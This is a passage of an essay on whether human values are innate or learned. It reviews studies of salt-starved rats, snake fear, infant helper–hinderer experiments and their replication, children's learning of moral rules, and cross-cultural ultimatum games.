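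The rat's innate reward function makes illness unpleasant, and its innate prior makes it likely to connect illness with what it recently tasted. Neither encodes which foods are poisonous. People learn in much the same way. Someone who catches a stomach bug after eating prawns may dislike them for years, even if she knows they weren't the cause.

### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

The learning rule above has a limitation, which is that it can only use rewards the learner has already received. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested whether rats have the same limitation. Their experiment had four stages:

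1. A metal lever came out of the wall with a sound, and eight seconds later a tube squirted water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came before sugar water, and a third predicted nothing.
2. After at least 50 pairings, the rats turned away from the salt lever, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall.
3. Drugs then made the rats' bodies react as if they were severely short of sodium, which they had never experienced before.
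4. The next day, the experimenters presented the levers again without any salt water.

The first time the salt lever appeared after the rats became short of sodium, they went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, before they had tasted salt in that state. Their reactions to the other two levers didn't change, so the drugs hadn't just made them more active or more interested in levers. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its appeal. There were only 12 rats, but the change was large and occurred in essentially all of them. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes earlier studies with similar results, in which rats short of salt drank a sour or bitter liquid that they had tasted only with salt.

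A reward that depends on the state of the body explains part of this. Let *H* be the body's sodium level, *H*\* the ideal level and *k* the amount that a drink adds. In a simple version, the drive to correct the level is D(H) = (H\* − H)², and the reward is the amount by which the drink reduces it:

r = D(H) − D(H + k)

Suppose a rat's drive is the squared distance from an ideal level of 10, and its reward is the reduction in drive. A drink that raises the level by 2 gives a reward of 0 − 4 = −4 to a rat already at 10, and 16 − 4 = 12 to a rat at 6. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* adds a drive function of this general kind to a standard learner.

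But this rule rewards the rat only once the salt arrives, and Robinson and Berridge's rats wanted the lever before then. Byrnes suggests in *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024) that a thought assessor had learned to predict salt when the lever appeared, and that the steering subsystem treated this prediction as bad when the rat had enough sodium and good when it didn't. On this account, the rat learns that the lever predicts salt, but its genes determine when salt is worth having.

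An older experiment by Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine seems to contradict this. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. When the experimenters later made them thirsty instead of hungry, they pressed the lever no more often than they pulled the chain, unless they had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty. Byrnes proposes that predictions of particular reactions fade if even a few seconds or steps separate an action from its result. In a related study, rats trained while hungry and tested while full kept pressing the lever for food, but didn't open the flap in front of the food. The smell of food might explain this, but a later study also found that rats needed less relearning for actions with nearly immediate results.

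If Byrnes is right, an innate rule can instantly reverse a learned dislike, but it has little direct influence on longer plans. Most human values involve longer plans, so the salt experiment provides little evidence about how innate rewards affect those values.

It is also unclear which circuits are responsible. In a separate group of rats, Robinson and Berridge found that the salt lever and the lack of sodium together raised activity in several reward areas, especially the nucleus accumbens. However, *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors there did not affect rats' salt appetite.

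### Snakes and flowers

Monkeys born in the wild usually fear snakes, but those raised in laboratories usually don't. In the 1980s Susan Mineka, Michael Cook and colleagues showed that laboratory monkeys quickly learn this fear by watching another monkey panic at a snake. To find out whether monkeys simply copy any fear they see, Cook and Mineka tested whether they would learn to fear flowers in the same way.

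In a study published in 1990, Cook and Mineka filmed monkeys reacting with fear and edited the films so that the same reaction seemed to be to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. One group of laboratory monkeys saw others fear snakes and stay calm near flowers, and a second group saw the opposite. The first group learned to fear snakes, but the second didn't learn to fear flowers. They also checked whether the flowers were just harder to see on film, and found that monkeys learned equally well to use either image as a signal for food. In an earlier study, monkeys had learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit.

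The laboratory monkeys had never met a snake before the experiments, so experience can't easily explain their selectivity. It might come from a readiness to fear anything long and scaly, which could also apply to the crocodile, rather than from an innate concept of snakes.

Human infants seem to have something similar. Vanessa LoBue and Judy DeLoache found that infants of 8 to 14 months turned to look at snakes faster than at flowers. In another study, they found that infants looked longer at films of snakes when they heard a frightened voice than a happy one, but the voice made no difference for other animals. The infants showed no sign of fear when they saw the snakes without a voice. Later, LoBue and other colleagues let young children play near live snakes and spiders in tanks, and the children mostly reacted with interest.

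LoBue concludes that infants are quick to notice snakes and to learn that they are dangerous, but aren't born afraid of them. Some evidence against this comes from a 2017 study by Stefanie Hoehl and colleagues, in which six-month-olds' pupils widened more at pictures of snakes and spiders than at flowers and fish. The researchers read this as a sign of stress, but pupils also widen with interest. For now, LoBue's view seems to fit the evidence better. If she is right, a common adult fear may start from a small bias in attention and learning that isn't itself a fear, and it would be a mistake to look for an innate version of every widespread value.

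### Sympathy and approval

Fear and salt are easier cases than moral values. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes four innate social rewards and attributes them all to a single circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. Which reward a person receives depends on whether she sees another person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about her.

| | He is thinking about her | He isn't thinking about her |
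|---|---|---|
| She sees him as a friend | Approval: she enjoys being liked and admired | Sympathy: she is pleased if he is happy and upset if he suffers |
| She sees him as an enemy | Provocation: she wants to pick a fight | Schadenfreude: she is pleased if he suffers |

These rewards don't correspond neatly to virtues. Helping a suffering friend relieves the discomfort that sympathy causes, but so does looking away or deciding that he doesn't matter. Byrnes thinks people often help anyway partly for approval, since they like to imagine others admiring their kindness. A person's mature compassion would therefore depend on the balance between several rewards and on what she has learned about who deserves concern.

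The wish for approval doesn't by itself explain why a student resents a classmate for cheating. When a reader raised a similar problem, Byrnes suggested that such anger develops in two steps. People first get angry with those who make their own lives worse. Everyone then learns that anger at an act signals disapproval of it, so a student who admires honest people can win their approval by being angry at a cheat. This explanation doesn't require an innate cheat detector, but nobody has tested it against the view that people have one. Byrnes also admits that he hasn't worked out how the brain reclassifies a friend as an enemy.

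Neural evidence directly supports parts of this picture. An Asterisk magazine essay sympathetic to Byrnes describes circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolated animals seek company, and others that control mating. It also describes dopamine neurons in songbirds that respond to how closely a note matches a song the bird learned from its tutor, so a reward can depend on what an animal has learned. Chen and Macosko cite patients who felt shame, despair or extreme generosity when doctors electrically stimulated the hypothalamus or midbrain.

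None of this shows that the circuit Byrnes proposes exists. Nobody has found neurons that mark other people as friends or enemies, and he thinks they may be among the hundreds of small, unstudied groups of neurons in the hypothalamus. He acknowledges that several separate circuits could have produced the same social behaviour. The *Asterisk* essay calls his theory "far from validated in its details" and says that testing it would probably take very large brain-mapping projects. There is good evidence that people find approval rewarding, but how much of this is innate and whether it shares a circuit with sympathy are still matters of conjecture.

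### How long the reward function might be

Byrnes's own estimates vary a lot. In one online discussion he suggested dozens to hundreds of lines of pseudocode, but in his reply to Miller he guessed perhaps thousands. In *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*, an earlier post he now considers out of date, he called the true reward "super complicated" because it depends on hormones, thousands of pain receptors and calculations involving millions of neurons.

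The estimates may differ partly because they count different things. "If a friend is in distress, give a negative reward" takes one line, but only if something else already detects friends and distress. Including the code for those detectors could make the function many times longer. At 40 bytes a line, 50 lines come to 16,000 bits and 5,000 lines to 1.6 million. The shorter function would be tiny compared with an adult's values even if those contain only a few million bits. The longer one would be tiny compared with billions of bits, but not with a few million. So (b) looks plausible if "simple" means simpler than adult values, but nobody has shown that the innate part is simple enough to write down.

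### Reversing a reward and adjusting it

Byrnes argues that a reward function can be short and still matter enormously, and gives the example of reversing AlphaZero's one-line reward. Similarly, in the biscuit example, if a sweet taste gave a reward of −1 and the child had the same experiences, the kitchen's value would be −0.9 instead of 0.9. So (b) can be true even if (c), the claim that the details of the innate part matter little, is false.

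Byrnes made this argument to a commenter, who agreed about the reversal but thought it an unrepresentative case. The commenter thought that brains would cope with most ordinary changes to their rewards, and that the data they learn from matter more. The commenter claimed that someone who controlled everything a sociopath experienced could give him much better values. When Byrnes asked what reward function the commenter would give a brain-like AI, the commenter answered that the choice of algorithm mattered less than the choice of data, and left the details to others.

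The mathematics gives the commenter some support. Suppose two learners go through the same events, but their rewards for each event differ by up to ε. The values they learn will then differ by at most

ε / (1 − γ)

If γ is 0.9, the limit is ten times ε. Doubling every reward doesn't change which option the learner prefers, because it doubles every value too. So a slight change to the reward function can't reverse every preference as flipping its sign does.

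However, the limit is much looser for learners that care more about the future, reaching a hundred times ε when γ is 0.99. Removing sympathy altogether also wouldn't be a slight change. The calculation assumes that both learners have the same experiences, but rewards affect which experiences a learner seeks. A child who enjoys company a little less may spend less time with other children and so learn less about them. Parents can't control a child's data as completely as the commenter's argument requires.

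Experiments on voles show that a small innate change can greatly affect attachment, but also that a change expected to be serious can have surprisingly little effect. Prairie voles form lasting pairs, but meadow voles usually don't. In 2004 Miranda Lim and colleagues used a virus to increase one type of hormone receptor in the forebrains of male meadow voles, and the animals became much more likely to prefer a familiar partner. In 2023 Kristen Berendzen and colleagues reported that prairie voles still formed pairs when born without a receptor for oxytocin, which researchers had long thought essential for pair bonding. Both studies concern only pair bonding, which is much narrower than a person's values.

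To decide between Byrnes and the commenter, researchers would need to vary rewards and experience separately. They could train many copies of an artificial learner in the same simulated society, with the reward for other agents' welfare at full strength, halved, removed or reversed. They could then keep the reward fixed and vary the upbringing. The important test would be how the agents later behave in unfamiliar situations where they could gain by exploiting others without being caught.

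If halving the reward made little difference and upbringing made a lot, the commenter would be right about ordinary changes. If agents with slightly different rewards began to exploit each other despite the same upbringing, Byrnes's concern would apply to more than reversals. The researchers should test both agents that choose their own experiences and agents that can't, because the commenter's case is strongest when someone else controls the data. The results would apply to people only as far as the agents resembled them, which is hard to judge while nobody knows what the human reward function contains.

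## What infants prefer and how children learn moral rules

Sympathy and a wish for approval would give a child reasons to behave well, but not knowledge of which acts are wrong. Some psychologists think infants can tell good behaviour from bad before they can talk. Some philosophers make a related argument about older children, who draw moral distinctions that nobody seems to have taught them. If either group is right, the innate part of human values includes more than a few rewards, which makes claim (b), that this part is simple, harder to defend.

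### Helpers and hinderers

In *Social evaluation by preverbal infants* (2007), Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a short play with wooden shapes that had large eyes. One shape, the climber, tried to get up a steep hill and kept sliding back. In some scenes a helper came from below and pushed it to the top, and in others a hinderer came from above and pushed it down. After the babies had watched both kinds of scene several times, an experimenter offered them the helper and the hinderer to see which one they would reach for.

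Medical Xpress (2007) reported that all 12 six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper. If the ten-month-olds had chosen at random, the chance of 14 or more picking the helper would have been about 1 in 480. In a second experiment, babies showed no such preference when the shapes pushed an object that didn't move by itself, so they weren't just favouring upward pushes. In a third, babies preferred a helper to a neutral shape and a neutral shape to a hinderer.

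The babies had nothing to gain from the climber's success, and the researchers considered this impartiality one ingredient of real moral judgement. Hamlin later argued in *Moral Judgment and Action in Preverbal Infants and Toddlers* that people have an innate moral core, which stays largely intact throughout life and constrains what they learn.

Scarf, Imuta and colleagues (2012), in *Social Evaluation or Simple Association?*, offered a simpler explanation. In the original play, the climber bounced when it reached the top, and babies may simply like bouncing. When the researchers made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer had pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. When the climber bounced in both scenes, babies had no clear preference.

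Hamlin (2015), in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*, replied that the climber looked steadily towards the top of the hill in her version but not in Scarf's, so the babies in Scarf's study might not have known what it wanted. She tested bouncing against gaze and concluded that the climber's gaze drove the preference for the helper. Buon, Jacob and colleagues (2014), in *Friend or Foe?*, ruled out some other simple explanations by using human actors. One actor comforted a person and harmed an object, and the other did the reverse with the same movements. Ten-month-old babies still preferred the actor who comforted the person.

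### The attempt with a thousand babies

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the basic result. Hamlin and Wynn (2011) reported that 75 per cent of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another to open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed to replicate this in two attempts, one as faithful as they could make it and one with small changes. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, ran the hill experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, but exactly half of their 32 infants reached for the helper.

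Individually, failures like these don't prove much, because the samples were small. In 2018 Francesco Margoni and Luca Surian combined the available studies in a meta-analysis and found that about two infants in three chose the character who behaved well. That is far below the 26 out of 28 in the original experiment, but well above chance. But a meta-analysis can't fully correct for failed experiments that nobody published, so researchers needed one large study with a plan fixed in advance.

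That study was ManyBabies 4, which Kelsey Lucca and a large group of colleagues, including Hamlin, reported in 2024 in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*. They tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents, using the same filmed version of the hill play. After exclusions, 567 infants aged between five and a half and ten and a half months remained. About 49 per cent chose the helper. In a control condition, where the characters pushed an object that had no goal, about 56 per cent chose the one that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance. The margin of error on the 49 per cent was roughly five points either way, so if two in three infants really preferred the helper in these films, the preference would have been very hard to miss.

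Michael Frank, one of the study's co-authors, warns in *Some thoughts on ManyBabies 4* (2024) against concluding too quickly that the original finding was false. He points out that the study tested a thousand babies but used only one set of films, so its result may not hold for other films. The films may have been too fast, for example. In an earlier ManyBabies project, the choice of method affected the results a good deal, and more than differences between populations did. Frank thinks it is still possible that babies do prefer helpers and that researchers don't know how to bring out the preference reliably. He finds this possibility uncomfortable too, because many experts designed the films together.

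Frank praises Hamlin for helping to see the project through even though it called her own work into question. She has recently struggled to replicate classic findings in her laboratory, though not online, according to the notes for It's Innate's podcast interview *Moral kombat (with Kiley Hamlin)* (2026). There have also been newer successes, including *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, which reports a preference for helpers using a different scene, in which one character wants a ball, and measuring looking instead of reaching. The paper suggests that the ball scene may produce a larger effect than the hill, and that a single reach is a noisy measure.

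Frank's caution is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the strong claim. The near-unanimous choices in 2007 suggested that any healthy baby would choose the helper. If infants do have a preference, it is weaker than that or depends on details of the display that nobody yet understands. Either possibility gives little support to the idea of a moral core that guides development.

### Newborns

Even if six-month-olds had passed every test, they would have had six months to learn. In *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions* (2025), Geraci, Surian and colleagues, including Hamlin, therefore tested babies who were about five days old. They showed the babies two films side by side, each with two plain grey balls. In one experiment, one ball approached the other or backed away from it. In two others, one ball pushed the other up a slope it had been trying to climb, or pushed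 it down. In the control films, the ball that received these actions never moved by itself. The table gives the average time the newborns looked at each film over two trials of up to a minute.

| Films | Friendly action | Unfriendly action | Newborns who looked longer at the friendly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Control | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
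| Helping and hindering | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| Control | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

Newborns sleep most of the day and see poorly at a distance, so they can hardly have seen many people help each other. Hamlin says in UBC's *Kindness counts* that it is "very unlikely they've learned this entirely from experience". That seems right, and the repeat experiment, which the researchers registered in advance, makes the result less likely to be a fluke.

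But all the newborns came from one hospital, and with only 18 babies in a group, a result of 14 out of 18 is compatible with a true rate from just over 50 per cent to above 90 per cent. The researchers also planned to repeat the control, but Geraci changed universities and lost access to newborns. In the original helping experiment, the preference appeared only in the first trial, and in that trial the control group looked longer at the ball being pushed *down*, which nobody had predicted.

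The control films also don't rule out the simple explanation that newborns prefer motions that match, without any notion of a goal. In the helping film, the ball moves up the slope by itself and then gets a push in the same direction, while in the hindering film the push reverses its movement. In the control films the ball is inert, so it has no movement to continue or reverse. Geraci and colleagues similarly acknowledge that the babies may have responded to how well the two balls' actions were aligned, which would make the preference social rather than moral. They expect the two to be hard to separate in films simple enough for newborns.

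Oddly, five-day-olds showed a preference that hundreds of older infants didn't. The difference between looking and reaching may explain this, or an early interest in well-matched movements might fade with age. Newborns similarly turn their heads to follow a face-like pattern, but Mark Johnson and colleagues found that this tendency declines in the second month, perhaps as the cortex takes over from older parts of the brain. Nobody has followed the same babies for long enough to find out whether their interest in well-matched movements also declines.

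### What a longer look can show

If babies look longer at one film than another, they can tell the films apart and something about that film holds their attention. Researchers have to infer why, and they don't always interpret longer looking the same way. In the 2007 paper, ten-month-olds looked longer when the climber went up to the hinderer than when it went up to the helper, and Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom took this as surprise. In newborns, researchers take longer looking as liking. Both interpretations may be correct, but researchers can't distinguish liking from surprise by looking time alone.

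Values last, and two minutes of looking can't show whether a preference will. Looking doesn't show approval either, since people stare at car crashes they wish hadn't happened. A preference is much closer to a value if a child will give something up for it, so that is a better test. Arber Tasimi and Wynn reported in 2016 that one-year-olds would take one cracker from a puppet that had behaved well over two from a puppet that had behaved badly, although most took the bad puppet's crackers when it offered eight. However, these children had already had a year of experience, and the experiment depends on the same sort of puppet show that has proved hard to replicate.

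In 2013 Hamlin and colleagues let infants choose between two foods and then showed them a puppet that preferred the other food. The infants preferred characters who treated this puppet badly. If that result holds up, it fits an innate sense of right and wrong less well than it fits Byrnes's proposal that people have different innate reactions to friends and enemies.

The newborn result may matter for values even if it concerns only attention. Babies who watch friendly encounters for longer have more chance to learn from them, much as a readiness to notice snakes makes it easier to learn to fear them. The innate prior would then include a bias in what babies attend to, but not a moral judgement.

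### Rules that nobody teaches

The other argument for innate morality starts from the moral distinctions that children make once they can explain what they think. Children of three or four tend to say that if the teacher allowed it, wearing pyjamas to nursery would be fine but hitting would still be wrong. The philosopher Susan Dwyer argued in 1999 that parents forbid both kinds of thing in much the same way and seldom explain the difference. Nina Powell, Stuart Derbyshire and Robert Guttentag reported in 2012 that children of five and six, like adults, judged harm worse when someone caused it than when someone let it happen. They also judged harm worse as a means to the person's goal than as a foreseen side effect.

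Adults draw these distinctions without being able to explain them. In a large internet survey that Marc Hauser, John Mikhail and colleagues published in 2007, 85 per cent of people thought it permissible to divert a runaway train from five people towards one, but only 12 per cent thought it permissible to push a man in front of the train to stop it. Most couldn't justify the difference. Pushing someone differs from diverting a train in several ways, so the researchers also used two cases without a push, in which the train turns onto a loop of track with one man on it. When the man's body stopped the train, 56 per cent approved. When a heavy object behind him stopped it and his death was a side effect, 72 per cent did. The distinction between means and side effects therefore influences people's judgements, but much less than the first comparison suggests.

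Mikhail, a legal scholar, compares this to grammar. English speakers know that some word orders are wrong long before they can state a rule, and Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too little evidence to work such rules out from nothing. This is the *poverty of the stimulus* argument, and Dwyer and Mikhail apply it to morality roughly as follows:

1. Young children distinguish acts from omissions, and means from side effects.
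2. Adults rarely teach these distinctions, and most couldn't put them into words.
3. What children see and hear is also consistent with simpler rules, such as a rule against letting anyone come to harm.
4. So something innate must steer children towards the subtler rules.

Mikhail thinks the mind automatically breaks an action down into its causes, goals, means and side effects, then applies innate principles to this analysis. He calls this system a universal moral grammar.

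### Learning from what parents don't say

Shaun Nichols and colleagues answered this argument in *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016). They accept that children make the distinctions without anyone explaining them, but argue that evidence consistent with two rules can still support one more than the other. Children seem to reason this way when they learn words. In experiments by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum, when an adult gave a new name to three Dalmatians, children thought it meant Dalmatians. When the adult named only one Dalmatian, children more often applied the word to other dogs. The three examples were also consistent with "dog", but if the word meant that, it would have been a strange coincidence for all three to be Dalmatians.

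Statisticians call this the *size principle*. If examples come at random from everything that a rule covers, the probability of any particular series of *n* examples is

P(examples | rule) = (1 / size of rule)ⁿ

so a rule that covers less gains on a wider rule with every example that fits both.

Suppose a child can think of ten ways to cause harm, such as hitting and biting, and ten ways to let it happen, such as watching her baby brother crawl towards a hot stove. The narrow rule forbids only the ten ways of causing harm, while the broad rule forbids all twenty. Each way of causing harm has a 1 in 10 chance of being the next example under the narrow rule and a 1 in 20 chance under the broad one, so the odds in favour of the narrow rule double each time she sees someone get in trouble for causing harm. Suppose also that she starts out thinking the broad rule is nine times as likely as the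 narrow one.

| Violations seen, all of them acts | Evidence for the narrow rule | Probability of the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 10% |
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 18% |
| 4 | 16 to 1 | 64% |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 99% |

All ten of her examples fit the broad rule, but the narrow rule is more likely. If the broad rule were true, she would probably have seen somebody get into trouble for standing by. One such case would rule out the narrow rule, if she were sure she had understood what happened. For example, most schools punish pupils who copy, but the honour code at the American military academy at West Point also forbids cadets to tolerate cheating by others. A cadet who hears of a classmate punished for keeping quiet about cheating has good reason to infer the broader rule.

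The calculation assumes that parents who believed in the broad rule would scold omissions as readily as acts, but they might not, because omissions are easier to miss. If they reacted to omissions only a tenth as often as to acts, each example would favour the narrow rule by a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, and the child would need 72 examples instead of ten to reach 99 per cent. That is still not many for a toddler, who may hear several rebukes a day.

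### The speech and the experiments

Nichols and colleagues looked at recorded conversations between adults and young children in CHILDES, a public linguistics archive. Nearly all the rebukes and prohibitions they found were about something a person did rather than something a person allowed. Children do hear that they must share their toys or feed the cat, so they learn that some omissions are wrong, but these particular duties don't add up to a general rule against letting bad things happen.

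The researchers also tested whether people's inferences follow the size principle. Adults saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and decided what else would break it. When all the examples were acts, they concluded that the rule forbade acts. When some examples involved leaving a situation as it was, they concluded that the rule forbade the outcome, however it came about.

However, people often settled on the narrow rule after a single example, which is faster than the size principle alone would predict. A nativist would attribute this to an innate bias. Alisabeth Ayars and Nichols proposed in 2017 that people had instead noticed that most rules they know are about acts, and expected the next one to be too. To test this, Ayars and Nichols taught some adults three rules against allowing an outcome, and those adults were then more likely to read a new rule the same way. So experience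 can at least shift the bias, though this doesn't prove that experience created it.

The argument is about small children, and results from adults may not apply to them because adults have had decades of practice with rules. Scott Partington, Nichols and Tamar Kushnir (2023) tested a related ability in children, which was working out whether a new rule applied to one group of people or to everyone. Children of seven and eight used the pattern of violations to decide. Those of five and six mostly assumed that the rule applied to everyone, whatever examples they saw. This is awkward for the learning account, since children of that age already judge harmful acts worse than omissions. The task may have been too demanding for them, but the learning account still needs evidence that three- or four-year-olds can learn the scope of a moral rule in this way. Studies in other societies would also help,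 especially where adults scold children for standing by.

The explanation also works better for the distinction between acts and omissions than for the one between means and side effects. Parents often scold children for side effects, as when a noisy game wakes the baby. A child who heard this would have evidence against a rule that forbade harm only as a means. She would learn that both kinds of harm are wrong, but not why harming someone as a means is worse than harming him as a side effect.

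A deeper objection is that parents scold children for harmful acts because they already think causing harm is worse than allowing it. The learning account explains how the distinction passes from parents to children, but not how it started, and a nativist can say that it started in the genes. It could also have started because acts are easier to see and to attribute to one person, and because everyone would constantly break a rule against allowing any harm. Any society that had to enforce its rules might therefore end up with a narrower rule against causing harm.

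### What the learner has to bring

Even if Nichols is right, the child in the calculation starts with two candidate rules that the size principle didn't supply. The principle would also favour absurd rules if she considered them. After five different examples, it would favour a rule that forbids only those five acts by 32 to 1 over the rule against all ten harmful acts. Children don't end up with such rules, so something must make them implausible from the start. That could be an innate preference for natural categories or the result of earlier learning, but earlier learning would also have required some initial preferences.

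She also has to tell causing from allowing, and a goal from a side effect. Measured by description length, most of the content is in concepts like these. Choosing between two equally plausible rules takes one bit, so the dispute over whether genes or parents determine that choice is about very little information. Describing cause, intention and harm would take far more, and both sides largely take these concepts for granted. Infants may learn some of them by watching people and objects. Until we know how much they learn this way, the success of the size principle can't establish claim (b).

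The child also has to treat what she sees as evidence about rules, even though it could just be evidence about what annoys her mother. Children do this readily. Marco Schmidt and colleagues reported in 2016 that three-year-olds who had seen an adult do something once with some odd objects, with no hint that it was the right way, objected when a puppet did it differently. This eagerness to find norms might be innate, or it might come from two years of being corrected.

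Finally, the child needs a reason to comply. Wanting approval could be one, but it would apply equally to rules about hitting and rules about pyjamas. In *Sentimental Rules* (2004), Nichols himself argued that rules against harm seem more serious because people already find others' suffering distressing. On his account, culture supplies the rule, and an emotional reaction that may well be innate is much of the reason people take it seriously.

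There is some evidence from prisons that people can learn moral rules without caring much about them. In a 2012 study, Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl asked 109 inmates to pick out which acts would be wrong even if no rule or law forbade them. Inmates with high overall scores for psychopathy, a condition marked by callousness and a lack of remorse, did about as well as the others, although they seem to have cared much less about whether an act was wrong.

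## How values vary and agree across societies

If children work out moral rules from what the people around them do and punish, children in different societies should grow up with somewhat different values. But we can't safely infer that values are learned because they vary between societies, or innate because societies share them.

Societies can share values because they face the same problems. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that hunters everywhere throw their spears pointed end first, and that no gene is needed to explain this. A rule against taking a neighbour's food might spread in much the same way, because people in a village without the rule would spend a lot of time guarding food.

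Societies can also differ without having learned different things. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that aliens replace every human with a jukebox. All the jukeboxes hold the same thousands of songs, and each plays one based on its location and the time. Jukeboxes in Rio would play a different song from those in Beijing, even though none had copied its neighbours. Such differences are called *evoked culture*, while *transmitted culture* is what people learn from parents, teachers and peers. Buss (2001) notes in *Human Nature and Culture* that many definitions of culture cover only what people pass on socially.

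Norenzayan (2006) describes a more realistic example from Tooby and Cosmides. People have strong norms of sharing and punish hoarding where hunting success varies a lot over time, but not where the food supply is steady. One innate mechanism could produce both patterns, though people could also discover for themselves that sharing protects them against bad luck.

Hyafil and Baumard (2022), in *Evoked and transmitted culture models*, give language as a typical case of transmission, because the best predictor of a person's language is her parents' language. Their typical case of evoked culture is family size, which fell from about six children per woman to about two as countries such as Iran and Korea grew richer, whatever their religious tradition. They add that most behaviour is a mixture of the two. For example, an evolved programme may influence when people start looking for partners, while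 going on dates is a custom.

The distinction matters for claim (a), that most of the information in values comes from experience, and claim (b), that the innate part is simple. If the genome stores eight possible norms for sharing food and local conditions select one, the environment supplies only the three bits needed to choose among them, and the genome supplies the rest. If children instead copy the norm from adults, the genome may need to supply little more than a tendency to copy.

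One way to separate the two is to see how fast values change when conditions do. In a simplified version of Hyafil and Baumard's model, the strength of a value in a society, *T*, changes each generation as follows:

T(next) = (1 − ρ)T + λE

Here *E* is a local condition such as wealth, λ is how strongly people respond to it, and ρ is how quickly the society loses its inherited values. If conditions stay the same, *T* settles at λE/ρ, and each generation closes a fraction ρ of the remaining gap. A society that suddenly becomes rich moves 90 per cent of the way to its new level in one generation if ρ is 0.9, but only 41 per cent of the way in five generations if ρ is 0.1. Hyafil and Baumard tested their full model, which also lets neighbouring societies influence each other, on simulated data. Most real studies observe each society only once, so their evidence is less direct.

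### Sharing money with a stranger

Much of the evidence on fairness comes from the *ultimatum game*, which Werner Güth and colleagues introduced in 1982. A proposer receives a sum of money and offers part of it to a responder. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer as little as possible.

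University students, by contrast, offer 40 to 45 per cent on average and reject offers of 20 per cent about half the time. These results vary little between countries, but students in different countries have a lot in common, so the consistency may not come from an innate sense of fairness.

In 1996 Joseph Henrich played the game with the Machiguenga, who farm small forest plots in the Peruvian Amazon, and found much lower offers. *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) then compared 15 small-scale societies, mostly foragers, herders and small farmers. The players didn't know who they were playing with, played once, and divided at least a day's wages. The table gives some of the results.

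| Society | Main livelihood | Mean offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera, Indonesia | Whale hunting and trade | 57% | Experimenter used invented offers |
| Aché, Paraguay | Gardening and foraging | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Au, Papua New Guinea | Foraging and gardening | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Tsimane', Bolivia | Forest gardening | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Hadza, Tanzania | Foraging | 33% | 13 of 55 |
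| Machiguenga, Peru | Forest gardening | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Quichua, Ecuador | Forest gardening | 25% | 0 of 14 |

People often played much as they behaved in daily life. In Lamalera, a designated person carefully divides each whale among the crew, the sailmaker and other members of the community. Aché hunters leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, to avoid seeming boastful. The Hadza share meat too, but complain about it, and some hunters wait until dark to sneak meat into their shelters. Among the Au, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, which may be why they sometimes rejected offers of more than half.

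Two features of a society together accounted for 47 per cent of the variation in average offers. One was how much people depended on cooperation outside the family, and the other combined their involvement in markets with the size and complexity of their society. The measures were rough. For most of them, the fieldworkers ranked their societies by standing in a line and swapping places until they agreed on the order. Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell whether markets make people fairer or fairer people trade more.

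Some comparisons between neighbours favour cultural transmission. In one Ecuadorian community, the Achuar and the Quichua live side by side and often intermarry. The experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of rejection, but the Achuar offered 43 per cent on average and the Quichua 25 per cent. Because their surroundings were almost identical, a response evoked by local conditions can't easily explain the gap. However, each group had only about 15 proposers.

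The Hadza are harder to classify. Those in the largest camp offered 40 per cent and those in smaller camps 27 per cent, even though camps are temporary and people move freely between them. This difference could be an evolved response to living among more people, or newcomers might quickly adopt the camp's habits.

Proposers may also have been cautious rather than fair. The researchers estimated which offer would have earned proposers the most, given how often responders in their society refused. Wherever they could make this estimate, the average offer was higher than the estimated one, but a very cautious proposer might have offered about as much. The *dictator game* removes this problem because the other player can't refuse. In that game, the Orma, Hadza and Tsimane' still gave away 31, 20 and 32 per cent on average, and almost all of them gave something.

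### Markets and religion

In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (2010), Henrich, Ensminger and colleagues reported a second round of games with better measures. They tested 2,148 people in 15 populations, ten of which were new. They measured a community's market integration as the average share of calories its households bought, which ranged from none among the Hadza to all in a town in Missouri.

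Offers were about two to three points higher, depending on the game, when market integration was 20 percentage points higher. The model predicted that people who bought all their food and belonged to a world religion (Christianity or Islam) would offer about 20 points more in the ultimatum game, and about 23 points more in the dictator game, than people who bought none and followed a local religion.

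The result for religion is much less secure than the result for markets. When the researchers controlled for differences between continents, the market result held but the religion result disappeared, because 89 per cent of people in the average population followed a world religion and the rest lived in only a few places. People in larger communities were also more willing to give up money to punish unfair offers, perhaps because gossip is enough to discourage bad behaviour in a small village.

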